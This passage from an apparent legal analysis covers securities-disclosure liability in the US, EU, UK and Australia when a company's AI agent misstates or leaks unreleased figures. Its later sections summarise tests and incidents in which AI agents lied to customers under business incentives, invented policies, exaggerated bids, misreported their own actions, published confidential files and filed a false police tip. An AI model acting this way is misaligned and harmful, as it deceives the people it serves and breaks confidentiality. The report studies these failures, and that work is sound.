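Larkfield might cite another part of the definition, under which a speaker who discloses information "in breach of a duty of trust or confidence to the issuer" isn't acting on its behalf. The SEC included this so that companies wouldn't be responsible when an employee improperly trades or tips off a friend. Even if Larkfield's agent had disobeyed an instruction not to discuss unreleased results, the exclusion shouldn't apply, because software owes nobody a duty of trust. Larkfield also can't easily argue that the agent isn't a person while claiming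 that it breached a duty only a person can owe. Black's case also suggests that breaking the company's rules isn't enough to trigger the exclusion, since the SEC still alleged that his email put American Commercial Lines in violation.

If a company's policy names the senior officials who may speak to investors, SEC staff don't apply Regulation FD to disclosures by other senior officials. By analogy, if Larkfield's policy allowed only its investor-page agent to discuss the company's finances, Larkfield might be able to argue that the rule doesn't cover a leak by its drill-repair chatbot. It couldn't make this argument for the investor-page agent, whose job is to talk to investors.

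The rule's text is least helpful when someone tricks the agent into revealing the figure, for example by posing as Larkfield's auditor. Larkfield could argue that this person took the information and that the company never disclosed it. The trickster would also face more legal risk than the investor in version B. In 2009 a federal appeals court held that a hacker who gets into a computer system by lying and trades on what he finds there can be liable for securities fraud, even if he owes the company no duty. But asking the same plain question five times isn't deception, and if the agent reveals the figure on the fifth try, Larkfield should treat the answer as its own disclosure.

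### Who can take action

Only the SEC can enforce Regulation FD. Under the rule, a company doesn't violate Rule 10b-5 by failing to publish information that only Regulation FD requires it to publish, so the person who bought the investor's 1,000 shares at $40 can't sue Larkfield for fraud merely because it broke Regulation FD. The SEC feared that private lawsuits would make companies stop talking to investors informally.

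Other claims are still possible. If Larkfield's Form 8-K misstated its revenue, investors could sue over it in the usual way. If an employee had set up the agent to tip off a friend, the employee and the friend could both face insider trading charges.

The SEC can seek a fine or an order to stop, and it can pursue an individual who caused the violation or knowingly helped. At Larkfield that might be a head of investor relations who read the transcript and decided to wait for April 28. The SEC treats a failure to publish as a continuing violation and has said it will probably seek heavier penalties for longer delays. A violation doesn't take away the company's right to use the SEC's shorter forms when it sells new securities. It doesn't remove the safe harbor for forecasts either, because Regulation FD isn't an antifraud rule.

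### Proposed changes in 2026

As of mid-July 2026, the SEC had not amended the general rule of Regulation FD since 2011 and had apparently not proposed adapting it to AI agents. One of its disclosure proposals concerns executives' and directors' pay (SEC, 2026).

The proposal to let companies report every six months would not change how Regulation FD works, according to Morgan Lewis' *SEC Proposes Optional Semiannual Reporting Framework for Exchange Act Issuers* (2026). But it could make leaks more likely. The law firm Sichenzia Ross Ference Carmel expects that companies with longer gaps between reports may hold more material nonpublic information. If Larkfield stopped publishing quarterly results and reported its first half on July 28, the first-quarter figure could stay secret for 17 weeks after the quarter ended instead of four, which would leave 13 more weeks in which an agent with access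 to the wrong folder could leak it.

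## How do the rules differ in the European Union, the United Kingdom and Australia?

Australia would treat Larkfield most harshly in version A, where its agent invents revenue of $230 million, because a misled investor there doesn't have to prove anyone was at fault. EU and UK regulators can act if the company should have known the figure was false, but investors there may struggle to get compensation. In version B, where the agent reveals the true figure of $200 million two weeks early, all three systems would normally require Larkfield to publish it quickly. All three are also stricter than US law towards the investor, who may break the law by selling.

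No court or regulator in the European Union, the United Kingdom or Australia appears to have applied the disclosure rules to an AI agent. Suppose Larkfield's shares trade in Frankfurt, London or Sydney instead of New York, and everything else stays the same.

### False figures under EU law

The main EU law is the Market Abuse Regulation. Its Article 12 treats spreading false information as market manipulation if the information is likely to send misleading signals about a share's price, but only if the person who spread it knew, or "ought to have known", that it was false or misleading (EUR-Lex, 2024). This standard is closer to negligence than to scienter.

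Larkfield could argue that nobody can know a sentence is false before the agent has written it. A regulator would reply that the finance department had the correct figure and that Larkfield chose to let the agent answer without checking. The regulator seems to have the better argument, since whether Larkfield "ought to have known" depends on what a careful company would have done.

In *Law at the Speed of AI*, Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) go further, arguing that after so many published incidents of AI agents exceeding their instructions, companies ought to know their own agents could do such harm. But they are writing mainly about negligence, where it is enough to foresee the general kind of harm. Under Article 12, the test is whether Larkfield ought to have known that this particular information was false.

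A regulator might also struggle to show that one private answer "disseminated" anything. The article covers dissemination through the internet or "any other means", but one investor who buys 1,000 shares is unlikely to distort the market. The case would be much easier to prove if the agent had given the same figure to hundreds of people or posted it publicly.

EU member states must set the maximum fine for market manipulation by a company at no less than €15 million or 15% of its annual turnover. If Larkfield's annual revenue is $800 million, 15% would be $120 million, though a regulator would surely seek far less for a single careless answer.

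The regulation leaves investors' compensation to national law. In Germany, for example, investors can claim compensation under securities law if a company intentionally or through gross negligence includes false inside information in an official announcement. A chat answer isn't such an announcement. German courts have held companies responsible for what their chatbots say, but German law rarely requires compensation for purely financial losses caused by ordinary carelessness, so the investor in version A might recover nothing.

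### Leaks and the EU duty to publish

US issuers have no general duty to publish all material information, but in the EU, Article 17 requires an issuer to publish inside information that directly concerns it "as soon as possible". Inside information is precise, not yet public, and likely to have a significant effect on the share price, meaning that a reasonable investor would probably use it in deciding whether to trade. Revenue 11% below analysts' expectations almost certainly qualifies, so Larkfield might have had to publish the figure before the agent told anyone.

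An issuer may delay publication if publishing immediately would probably harm its legitimate interests and it can keep the information confidential. Until June 2026 the delay also had to be unlikely to mislead the public. The EU now requires instead that the delayed information not contrast with the issuer's latest public announcement or other communication on the same matter. Regulation Tomorrow (2026) reports that the European Commission has adopted rules describing situations where such a contrast exists.

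A company that uses AI agents could unintentionally fail to meet the new condition. Suppose Larkfield is lawfully delaying news of a failed product, and its agent tells an investor that the product is selling well. If the agent's answer counts as a communication by Larkfield, the company may lose its right to delay the news. It isn't clear that a private chat counts, but a company that uses an agent to communicate with investors would find it awkward to argue that the agent's answers aren't communications.

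In version B, Larkfield can no longer ensure confidentiality, so Article 17(7) requires it to publish as soon as possible. Unlike the duty under Regulation FD, this duty doesn't depend on a senior official learning of the leak. Larkfield could still argue that it couldn't have published sooner because nobody had read the chat log, but a regulator could ask why nobody had. Not knowing about the leak therefore helps the company less than it would under the US rule.

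Article 17(8) is the closest equivalent of Regulation FD. If an issuer discloses inside information to a third party in the normal course of its work, it must publish the information simultaneously, or promptly if the disclosure was unintentional. The recipient need not be a shareholder or a market professional, but the rule exempts disclosures to anyone who owes a duty of confidentiality. Version B probably fits Article 17(7) better, with much the same result, because revealing unreleased revenue to an investor is unlikely to be a normal part of anyone's work.

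Larkfield may also have broken Article 10, which forbids anyone with inside information from disclosing it outside the normal exercise of a job, profession or duties. The article covers companies as well as people, and its text doesn't expressly require the disclosure to be intentional.

The EU also bars the investor from using the figure to sell shares if the investor knows, or ought to know, that it is inside information. US law under *Dirks* seems to require that an insider leaked the information for personal benefit, but EU law does not. The investor who avoided a $6,000 loss could therefore probably keep the money under US law but might face a penalty under EU law. The investor could reasonably argue that an answer on a company's official website looked public, but a professional fund manager would find this harder to argue. UK and Australian insider trading laws also don't require that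 whoever leaked the information breached a duty.

### The 2026 change for mergers and other long processes

Since June 5, 2026, companies in the EU no longer have to publish the intermediate steps of a drawn-out process such as a merger, only its final event. Arthur Cox's *EU MAR Reforms* (2026) adds that they must still disclose those steps if they can no longer keep them confidential. A Commission regulation published in July gives examples of final events and when they occur, according to Ganado Advocates' *Publication of EU delegated regulations supplementing the Market Abuse Regulation*.

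This makes an AI agent's leak more damaging than before. If Larkfield is discussing a takeover, it can now stay silent until the final event without justifying a delay. But if its agent reveals the talks to one investor, Larkfield may have to announce them at once, perhaps before the two sides have agreed on a price.

The UK has kept the older approach, under which an intermediate step can be inside information that a company must publish unless it has grounds to delay. *EU MAR and UK MAR* (Tricot, Hutter and colleagues, 2026) warns companies with shares in both markets to watch both sets of rules. If an agent serves investors in London and Frankfurt, its silence may break UK rules even when EU law allows it.

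### Telling people that they are dealing with an AI

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has applied since August 2, 2026. It requires an AI system's provider to ensure that people are told they are interacting with AI by the start of the first interaction, unless this is obvious. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* defines the provider as whoever develops a system, or has it developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. This will often be the chatbot supplier, but it could be Larkfield if Larkfield commissioned the agent and runs it under its own name.

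In its July guidelines, the European Commission (2026) interprets Article 50 as also requiring AI agents to disclose on whose behalf they are acting. The notice can't be hidden in terms of use that people rarely read. If an agent discloses that it is acting for Larkfield, it will be very hard for Larkfield to claim later that the agent's answer wasn't its own.

The rules are stricter for cloned voices and faces. A company that uses a deepfake must disclose it by the time people first see or hear it. Customers Bancorp's chief executive disclosed his AI clone to listeners about half an hour into the earnings call, which would now be too late in the EU.

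Companies must also label AI-generated text that they publish to inform the public about matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and someone holds editorial responsibility. One of the European Commission's examples is an AI-altered corporate report containing investor information on a listed company's website. A chatbot's answer that only the user can see doesn't count as published. If Larkfield's agent posted the $230 million figure on the company's website without review, the post would probably need a label, while the same figure in a chat would need only the notice that an AI was answering.

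A company can avoid the label only if someone with relevant knowledge examines the substance of the draft and at least checks the facts. Skimming or automated review isn't enough, and the company loses the exemption if an AI system makes a substantive change after the reviewer has signed off.

A company that breaks Article 50 can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For smaller companies, the limit is the lower of the two. For Larkfield, 3% would be $24 million. Complying doesn't make a false figure lawful, but it could affect whether an investor acted reasonably in relying on the figure, since one purpose of the notice is to stop people from trusting AI answers too much.

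### Compensation in the United Kingdom

The UK kept its own version of the Market Abuse Regulation after leaving the EU, including the "ought to have known" test for false information. Investors who want compensation usually have to meet a much more demanding test.

Section 90A of the Financial Services and Markets Act makes issuers liable for false statements in certain published information, with the details set out in *Financial Services and Markets Act 2000, Schedule 10A* (2000). The issuer is liable only if "a person discharging managerial responsibilities" knew that the statement was untrue or misleading, or was reckless about it. In an ordinary company, this means a director, and other senior executives count only if the company has no directors. If Larkfield's head of investor relations, who isn't a director, read a false answer and did nothing, her knowledge wouldn't make the company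 liable under the schedule. Even under the Fifth Circuit's narrow approach in *Southland*, the knowledge of officials outside the board can count if they approved the statement or supplied information for it.

The schedule covers information that an issuer publishes through an official news service for company announcements, or publishes elsewhere if the issuer has announced through such a service that it is available. A live chat answer probably meets neither condition. Larkfield could announce the launch of its investor chatbot through the service, but not the availability of an answer that the agent hadn't yet written.

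That could hurt Larkfield, because the schedule also protects companies. For the information it covers, it bars most other investor claims against the issuer and most claims against anyone else, such as an officer or an AI supplier. Without this protection, the investor in version A could sue for negligence.

The investor would still have to show that Larkfield had taken responsibility for the accuracy of its answer. In *Caparo v. Dickman* (1990), the UK's highest court refused to hold auditors liable to an investor who had relied on a company's audited accounts to buy its shares, because the audit was meant to help shareholders oversee the company, not to guide investment decisions. Larkfield has a more direct relationship with an investor when its agent answers that investor's question on its investor page, especially if the investor has said they will decide whether to buy based on the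 answer. Larkfield might therefore owe compensation for a careless chat answer, even though it would owe nothing under the schedule for an equally careless official announcement.

In version B, the person who bought the investor's shares would have little chance of compensation. The schedule covers losses from late publication only if a director acted dishonestly in delaying it, and a director who never heard of the leak wouldn't have done so.

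The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the UK markets regulator, can sometimes get investors their money back anyway. In 2017 the supermarket chain Tesco agreed to compensate investors for a trading update that had overstated its expected profits, at an estimated cost of £85 million plus interest. The FCA didn't suggest that the parent company's directors knew, or should have known, that the update was false, but people below the board did know. In version A nobody knew, so the FCA would have to show that Larkfield should have known.

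### Can software be an "associated person"?

Under the UK's Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023, a large organization commits an offense if an "associated person" commits fraud intending to benefit the organization, unless it had reasonable procedures to prevent fraud. The offense took effect on September 1, 2025, and carries an unlimited fine. Prosecutors don't have to show that any director or manager knew of the fraud. The offense can also apply to foreign companies if the fraud has a sufficient link to the UK.

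An associated person is an employee, agent or subsidiary, or anyone else who performs services for the organization or on its behalf. An AI agent is very unlikely to qualify, even though it performs services in the everyday sense, because software isn't a legal person. Even if a court decided that it did qualify, the AI agent would have to commit the underlying fraud, which requires dishonesty. The accidental $230 million answer in version A is therefore not an offense under this law.

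However, if an employee planted the false figure in the agent's source documents to attract investment in Larkfield, the company would have to prove that it had reasonable procedures against such fraud. A supplier could also be an associated person if it operated the chatbot on Larkfield's behalf, but probably not if it only sold Larkfield the software.

Parliament wanted companies to police the people who act for them. As companies replace those people with software, fewer false statements will involve a person who could have committed fraud.

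### Misleading conduct in Australia

Section 1041H of Australia's Corporations Act forbids conduct in relation to a financial product that is "misleading or deceptive or is likely to mislead or deceive", as quoted by Mondaq. Shares are financial products. The investor doesn't have to prove fault, so in version A it doesn't matter how long Larkfield tested the agent or whether any employee knew the true revenue. The investor must still show that the answer caused a loss, which raises the same questions as in the US.

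The supplier may bear part of that loss, because Australian courts can divide damages for misleading conduct among the parties responsible. If the investor lost $6,000 and a court found the supplier liable for 40% of the loss because of a faulty update, Larkfield would pay $3,600 and the investor would have to collect the other $2,400 from the supplier. A court can also reduce the award if the investor was careless.

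Australia also reaches nearly the opposite result from the US in version C, where the agent makes up a forecast of 12% growth. Section 769C of the Federal Register of Legislation's *Corporations Act 2001* (2001) treats a statement about the future as misleading if the speaker had no reasonable grounds for it. Larkfield would probably be protected in the US because no executive had approved the forecast, but in Australia it would find it very hard to show reasonable grounds for a forecast nobody had considered.

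### Continuous disclosure in Australia

Companies listed on the Australian Securities Exchange (ASX) must immediately tell the exchange about information that a reasonable person would expect to have a material effect on their share price. They can hold back some information, such as internal management figures, while it stays confidential. In version B the agent ends that confidentiality, so Larkfield must tell the exchange.

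Since 2021, a company that breaks this duty has faced civil penalties and compensation orders only if it knew that the information would materially affect its share price, or was reckless or negligent about this. The *Treasury Laws Amendment (2021 Measures No. 1) Act 2021* (Federal Register of Legislation, 2021) introduced this fault requirement in section 674A. The Australian Treasury (2021) said the change would discourage opportunistic class actions.

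This may not help Larkfield much in version B, because the required fault concerns the information's effect on the share price, not the leak. Larkfield's finance chief surely knew that such weak revenue would move the price. Larkfield could be liable under a literal reading of the section even if nobody had noticed the agent's answer.

The 2021 law also stops investors from using section 1041H to avoid the fault requirement. If a company's failure to disclose would have been unlawful only under the old no-fault test, it isn't misleading conduct either. In version A, Larkfield might argue that the investor is really complaining about Larkfield's failure to disclose the true revenue figure. This argument is weak because the investor asked a question and got a false answer.

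It is harder to decide whether a company "has" unread information in its chat logs. Suppose an agent has wrongly promised 100,000 customers a longer warranty, at a likely cost of $6 million, and no officer knows. *Continuous disclosure*, an analysis by the law firm Johnson Winter Slattery, explains that a company has information if an officer ought reasonably to be aware of it. An Australian appeals court confirmed this approach in *Crowley v. Worley* in May 2026, but Worley has asked the High Court to hear an appeal.

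Larkfield could cite a 2025 ruling in favor of Commonwealth Bank. The same appeals court held that the bank didn't have certain information merely because a database search and some calculations would have revealed it. Chat logs are similar to that database, but the court tied its decision closely to the bank's circumstances. A company that has an obvious reason to check what its agent is promising customers would have a weaker case.

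The first ruling on section 674A's fault requirement concerned the airline Rex. In February 2023, Rex told the market it was optimistic about making an operating profit that financial year. *Rex held accountable for continuous disclosure failure* (2026), a statement from the Australian markets regulator ASIC, reports that the court found Rex had no reasonable grounds for that optimism from April 14 onward. Rex didn't warn investors until June 20, when it forecast a $35 million loss.

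Justice Black, the judge in the Rex case, held in June 2026 that the company had been at least reckless. The law firm Johnson Winter Slattery points out that he didn't identify who at Rex had been reckless. If other courts follow him, Australian investors might not have to find a person with a guilty state of mind, the requirement that defeats most US fraud claims over AI agents. The firm prefers a reading that requires the people responsible for disclosure, typically the board, to have actually known the information. On that reading, Larkfield wouldn't be liable over the warranty promises until its board learned of them.

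The Rex ruling is a weak precedent because the company had collapsed and nobody represented it in court. ASIC lost its separate claim that the original forecast was misleading, and in August 2026 it gave notice that it intended to appeal the dismissal of part of its case.

### The three systems compared

| System | Fault required | Who pays | Effect on unreviewed AI statements |
|---|---|---|---|
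| EU: false information | Company knew or ought to have known | Company, in fines; compensation depends on national law | Failing to check may be enough, but one private answer may not count |
| EU: leaks | None stated in the duty to publish | Company, in fines; also an investor who trades on the leak | Company must publish, and unread logs are a weak excuse |
| UK: official announcements | A director knew or was reckless | Company | Compensation is unlikely if no director saw the text |
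| UK: live answers | Negligence, if the company took responsibility for the answer | Company | Investors may have a better claim than over an official announcement |
| UK: failure to prevent fraud | An associated person's fraud, without reasonable procedures to prevent it | Company, in fines | No offense if only the software went wrong |
| Australia: misleading conduct | None | Company, and the supplier if it is also liable | Company is liable for a false answer however carefully it tested the agent |
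| Australia: continuous disclosure | Knowledge, recklessness or negligence about the effect on the share price | Company, and sometimes officers who were involved | A leak can make the company liable before anyone notices it |

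## How often do AI agents misstate facts or leak confidential information?

No one appears to have measured how often agents that answer investors misstate facts or leak confidential information. In the nearest tests, results vary widely by model. When customer service agents had a business reason to deny customers a refund or other remedy, one model never lied and another lied in more than half of the conversations. In a test where agents published a business report, they leaked confidential information in 87 of 100 runs. Researchers chose these tasks because something could easily go wrong in them, so Larkfield can't use the rates to predict how many of its investors will get a wrong answer next month. The rates are more useful for comparing models and learning what kinds of mistakes to expect.

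### Honest errors about company figures

In an early test, giving a model access to documents increased both its correct and its wrong answers. *FinanceBench* (Islam et al., 2023) tested GPT-4 Turbo on 150 questions about listed companies' filings. Without any documents, the model failed to answer 88% of them, answered 9% correctly and got about 3% wrong. Given most of the relevant filing, it answered 79% correctly and 17% incorrectly. Wrong answers rose about sixfold because the model now attempted nearly every question. For a company, each wrong answer is a potential misstatement, which is more serious than the inconvenience of getting no answer.

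*Finance Agent Benchmark* (Bigeard et al., 2025) tested agents on 537 harder questions of the kind financial analysts research. The agents could search the web and the SEC's database of filings. The best model, OpenAI's o3, answered 46.8% correctly. Models have improved greatly since both tests, and most shareholders ask easier questions, so a current investor chatbot should do much better.

Neither result is much evidence about version A, where the investor asks for a figure that Larkfield hasn't published. An agent could score 99% on questions about published filings and still invent a number whenever the filings don't contain the answer, so Larkfield would need to test it separately on questions about unpublished figures.

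More recently, the AI safety institutes of Singapore and South Korea tested three unnamed models on 12 routine office tasks, such as handling refunds, summarizing meetings and writing help pages. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, 2026) reports that the agents met between 74% and 94% of the criteria for correct work, depending on the model and the test setup. Many of the failures, such as forgetting to send an email, were not false statements. But the reviewers also found agents that misreported their own actions. An agent that tells a customer it has issued a refund when it hasn't has made a false statement, even if it quoted the refund policy correctly.

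### Lying to customers under a business incentive

*Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) distinguishes lies from mistakes by first asking each model a neutral question, such as whether a particular customer is entitled to a refund. The model's lying rate includes only conversations in which it had already answered that question correctly.

The test covers 112 cases in eight areas, including airline refunds, security deposits and health insurance claims. In 64 of them, a written rule entitles the customer to what they ask for, and in the other 48 the company is right to refuse. The test runs each case with 18 models, a simulated customer and three sets of instructions. One set was neutral. Another gave the agent a private business goal that favored the company but did not tell it to lie. The third told it to deny the entitlement and make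 up an explanation.

With only the business goal, the models lied in about 24% of scored conversations on average, and with instructions to lie, in about 69%. The averages hide most of what a company would want to know. These are the rates for eight of the models, averaged over the customer's starting level of trust:

| Model | Lied with a business goal only | Lied when told to |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0% |
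| Claude Opus 4.8 | Under 1% | Under 1% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2% | 37% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 4% | 83% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 13% | 87% |
| Grok 4.3 | 24% | 84% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 38% | 86% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 53% | 86% |

Gemini 3.5 Flash lied roughly three times as often as Gemini 2.5 Flash, so a newer model isn't necessarily more honest. A company should repeat its tests when it upgrades its chatbot's model.

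A score of 0% doesn't guarantee that a model will never lie. GPT-5.5 had at most 192 scored conversations with the business goal, and a model that lied in 1% of such conversations would have roughly a 15% chance of telling no lies in 192 of them. At a 1% rate, if 500 people a month asked for something they were owed, the agent would wrongly refuse about five of them.

Outside debt collection, between 82% and 96% of the lies involved a false policy, such as an invented rule about opened packages. Air Canada's chatbot did the opposite when it promised Jake Moffatt a refund that the airline's policy ruled out. Customers who are wrongly refused may be less likely to sue, because they may never find out that the policy was false.

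The simulated customers could look up the real policy, but they did this less often when they trusted the agent. Among the 11 models that lied most, customers with low initial trust caught 72% of the lies told under the business goal, and those with high trust caught 32%. The researchers programmed the customers to behave this way, so the difference isn't evidence about real people.

The test closely resembles a customer service chatbot's work, but an investor chatbot has no refund to withhold, so the resemblance there is looser. An investor chatbot might have a comparable incentive if Larkfield told it to keep shareholders confident, and the results suggest that this instruction alone could lead some models to make false statements.

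### Lying to win a contract

A second test, from *Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai and colleagues, 2026), gave agents an even stronger reason to lie. Pairs of agents bid for a client's work in 50 invented scenarios, and each agent's only goal was to be chosen. Each had a private profile of its real abilities, costs and limits. The client, played by GPT-4o, saw only the bids. A second copy of GPT-4o compared the bids with the profiles and counted the falsehoods.

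Without being told to deceive, the six models made at least one false claim in an average of 88% of single-round sessions. Explicit permission to deceive raised the average only to 94%. The first average is probably the source of an 88% false-claim figure for AI agents that was circulating in September 2026. One exaggeration was enough for a session to count, so the figure doesn't mean that 88% of what the agents wrote was false.

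The agents then reviewed how a session had gone and rewrote their strategies. Their average win rate rose from about 6% to 37%, and the share of sessions with a falsehood rose from 88% to 94%. *Evolving Deception* concludes that competition pushes agents towards deception because deception helps them win. The results only partly support this. Deception rose far less than the win rate, so the agents may mostly have learned to write better bids. Gemini 2.5 Pro won every contract after a version of this review that told it to favor honesty.

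Oddly, some agents guided towards honesty made more than five deceptive claims per session by the paper's measure, while agents without guidance made fewer than four. The paper attributes this to more intense rhetoric. Another possible explanation is that GPT-4o counted ordinary sales talk as deception, although the paper reports that GPT-4o's judgments closely matched those of human annotators. US courts would dismiss much of that sales talk as puffery if a company said it to investors.

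The bidding test is a fair model of an agent that sells, such as one that pitches a start-up to investors, but not of one that answers investors' questions using filings and gains nothing from their decisions.

People also lie when it pays. In *Deception* (2005), the economist Uri Gneezy had students advise a stranger on which of two payments to choose. When lying earned the student an extra $1 and cost the stranger $1, 36% lied. The share fell to 17% when the student still gained $1 but the stranger lost $10, and rose to 52% when both the gain and the loss were $10. The better models in the customer service test lied far less than these students, and the worst lied about as much. The comparison is rough. The students were anonymous and kept the money, while a human service employee might lose a job for lying and an AI agent has no money to gain.

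### Leaks while publishing a report

The test closest to unreviewed publishing comes from Cyberhaven, a data security company. Business Quarter's *AI agents disclose confidential corporate information* (2026) describes the test, in which agents running on five models had to prepare and publish a report on six months of product performance. They could use internal files that included board materials and customer data marked confidential. Information from the confidential files became public in 87 of 100 runs.

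Three open-weight models, which anyone can download, leaked confidential information in 57 of 60 runs, including 16 in which they published entire confidential files. The other two models leaked in 30 of 40 runs. The agents often noted during the task that the information was confidential but published it anyway.

Cyberhaven has a commercial interest in alarming results, since it launched a product called Agentic Data Security on November 5, 2026 (Cyberhaven, 2026). The test did not include that product. The test was also harsh in that the simulated user told any agent that asked for permission to use its own judgment, which a careful manager wouldn't do. But this explains few of the 87 leaks, because in 69 the agent never raised the confidential material with the user, and in 54 it published before the user had replied at all.

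Human reviewers checked 29 runs and confirmed that confidential information had become public in all of them, so the leaks were probably real. The reviewers agreed with the automated classification in only 26 of the 29. All 100 runs used the same invented company and task, so the results show how five models handle that task but can't establish how often agents leak in general.

A six-month performance report is much like Larkfield's half-year results announcement, and Larkfield's board papers are likely to contain unreleased revenue figures and merger plans. An agent that uses the same folder to write an otherwise harmless product update could include that information.

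### Leaks in routine office work

Academic and government tests show the same failure at lower but still high rates. In the Singaporean and Korean institutes' tests, nobody tried to trick the agents, but they still broke at least one data-handling rule in about 42% of the scorable runs combined.

In one task, a customer with a delayed laptop order keeps pressing the agent for the supplier's name and prices, which the agent may not share. A persistent investor might press a company's agent in much the same way. In Singapore's runs, two of the three models completed the task in all ten attempts but broke at least one confidentiality rule each time, while the third never broke any. A company that checked only whether the agent had answered the customer's question would have rated all three models excellent on this task.

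The third model followed every rule in all 60 of Singapore's runs of the tasks that Singapore had designed, but in only 33 of 55 on the Korean-designed tasks, which included publishing a project summary and writing public help articles. Its perfect record on one set of tasks therefore did little to predict its record on the other. The test setup also affected the results. On the Singaporean tasks, the same model was fully correct and fully safe in 58% of Singapore's runs but only 35% of South Korea's, although the institutes had tried to align their tests.

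*CI-Work* (Fu, Qin and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from Microsoft and a Chinese university, separates messages to colleagues from messages to outsiders. It simulates 125 office tasks in which an agent has to write a message using search results that typically contain four facts the recipient needs and four the recipient shouldn't see. Depending on the model, the agents disclosed at least one sensitive fact in 15.8% to 50.9% of tasks. Most models leaked less often when the recipient was an outsider. GPT-5 leaked something in 28% of all tasks and in 17% of those with an outside recipient. For GPT-4.1, the rates were 26% and 8%.

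Agents leaked some kinds of confidential information more often than others. When writing to outsiders, Grok-3 disclosed 13% of the sensitive financial items it had found but 45% of the internal drafts. Both figures come from small samples, but the difference still matters for Larkfield because in version B the unreleased revenue figure may well be in a draft press release.

Agents that passed on more of the needed facts also tended to leak more, and using a larger model or more reasoning didn't solve the problem. Even GPT-5 left out about 7% of the needed facts, so its messages could omit necessary information and still leak confidential information. Some disagreement about what counts as sensitive is normal, and people checking the benchmark's labels agreed with them between 82.5% and 95% of the time.

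LeadDev, a publication for engineering managers, describes a *CI-Work* example in which an agent had to negotiate a software renewal. The agent gave the supplier suitable details, such as current usage, but also revealed the company's contingency budget and a planned acquisition that would increase the number of users. Regulation FD usually wouldn't apply, because a software supplier is neither a market professional nor, in most cases, a shareholder. But someone at the supplier would know about a possible deal before the market did.

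The spread between models is even wider in AgentCIBench, a test of agents using personal apps. Among agents that completed most of their tasks, UKP Lab, a German research group, found leakage rates from 14.0% for Claude Opus 4.7 to 98.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. GPT-5.4 kept its rate fairly low mainly by refusing 41.9% of the time. Personal calendars and messages are very different from corporate disclosures, but the refusals raise the practical question of whether Larkfield would accept an agent that often declines to answer in exchange for greater safety.

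Only one of these tests had an investor as the recipient, and it is the weakest of them. *AI agents don't fail consistently — they fail unpredictably*, a Substack post by tetherresearch, reports running each scenario five times. In one scenario, an agent writing to an investor mentioned acquisition talks and an unsustainable rate of spending in all five runs. In nine others, the agent never included the sensitive data. Five runs are too few to show that a scenario is safe, since an agent that leaks 10% of the time has a 59% chance of not leaking in five attempts.

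Repeated attempts can also make a leak likely even when the rate per conversation is low. Suppose Larkfield's agent can access the revenue figure and reveals it in 2% of conversations. If each conversation is independent, an investor who opens 50 of them has about a 64% chance of getting the figure at least once.

These tests didn't measure how often human employees leak information when doing the same tasks, so they can't show that agents are worse than people. An employee who published board papers in most attempts would presumably soon lose the job, but employees also send emails to the wrong person, and few companies count how often.

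### Incidents outside the laboratory

Real incidents show that these failures happen, but not how often, because nobody knows how many similar tasks went well. *AI coding agents leaked 13,000 internal company screenshots to public GitHub repos* (Markovic, 2026) describes the largest leak reported so far, in which coding agents publicly posted internal images, some showing billing records, on the code-sharing site GitHub. *AI agents leak 13K screenshots from 343 tech firms* (Corvin, 2026) adds that the images exposed customer records and unreleased product features. For a listed company, news of an unreleased product can be material, and most investor relations departments would not think to supervise a coding agent.

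On July 18, 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder through a Philadelphia police web page, inventing an account of seeing someone near the scene. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, was testing whether the model could make up and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen websites. ITmedia NEWS's *AnthropicのAI、未解決殺人事件で警察に虚偽の情報提供 米政権は「通知と是正は義務」と警告* (2026) reports that the tip included no name or contact details and that the police system treated it as spam, so no detective followed it up.

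Based on the records, Anthropic said, Claude appeared to be only producing an example for its task, not trying to deceive anyone. Whether Claude meant to deceive would matter in a fraud case, but not to a victim's family. The police objected that the tip was presented as a witness's account. Anthropic also told the State Department that its models had submitted 20 visa application forms, one in May and 19 in August. Officials processed none of them.

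Anthropic found the false tip on September 28 while reviewing its own test records, 72 days after the model sent it, and told the police on October 7. The police called the delay unacceptable. In version A, Larkfield would have only two weeks to notice an error before it published its results.

A company could also repeat the original mistake. If Larkfield tested a publishing agent on its live investor page by asking for a sample earnings announcement, the agent might post one with made-up figures, and investors could not tell that it was a test.

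### How much corporate text AI writes

Error rates matter more as companies use AI for more of what they publish. *The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society* (Liang et al., 2025) analyzed 537,413 corporate press releases, among other texts, and estimated that by late 2024 AI had written or substantially altered up to 24% of the press releases' text. The estimate relies on changes in word frequency across many documents, so it can't identify which releases used AI, and it misses AI text that people edited heavily. Two years later, the share is probably higher.

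AI presumably drafted most of that text, and a person decided whether to release it. The estimate is therefore little evidence of how many companies let agents publish or answer on their own. But it does suggest that many communications departments already have AI writing tools and use them routinely, and would only need to let an agent release the text instead of a person.

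## How well have controls on human spokespeople worked?

Controls have worked best on statements that companies prepare in advance, and worst on people who speak quickly and often. In 2018 Tesla agreed to oversee what Elon Musk posted about the company, but about three months after its approval policy took effect, he hadn't submitted any posts for approval. Reviewers also miss problems in the work people do submit. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the private body that polices US brokerage firms, found fault with about one in ten of the communications it checked from 2023 to 2025, even though a qualified supervisor had to approve each one first.

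### What companies already do

A listed company usually lets only a few people speak to investors, such as the chief executive, the finance chief and the head of investor relations. Everyone else has to pass investors' questions on to them. Many companies also observe a quiet period, often from around the end of the quarter until the results come out, when even the authorized speakers decline to discuss current business. US law doesn't require this kind of quiet period, but having one reduces the risk of a leak when insiders know much more than the market. April 14 would fall within Larkfield's quiet period, so a human officer would probably have told the investor to wait until April 28.

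Larger companies often have a disclosure committee of lawyers, accountants and managers, which meets before each quarterly report to decide what the company must tell investors. The SEC recommended such committees in 2002 but didn't require them. Before an earnings call, finance staff check the figures in the script against the accounts, lawyers read the text, and executives rehearse answers to likely questions. The company then keeps a recording or transcript.

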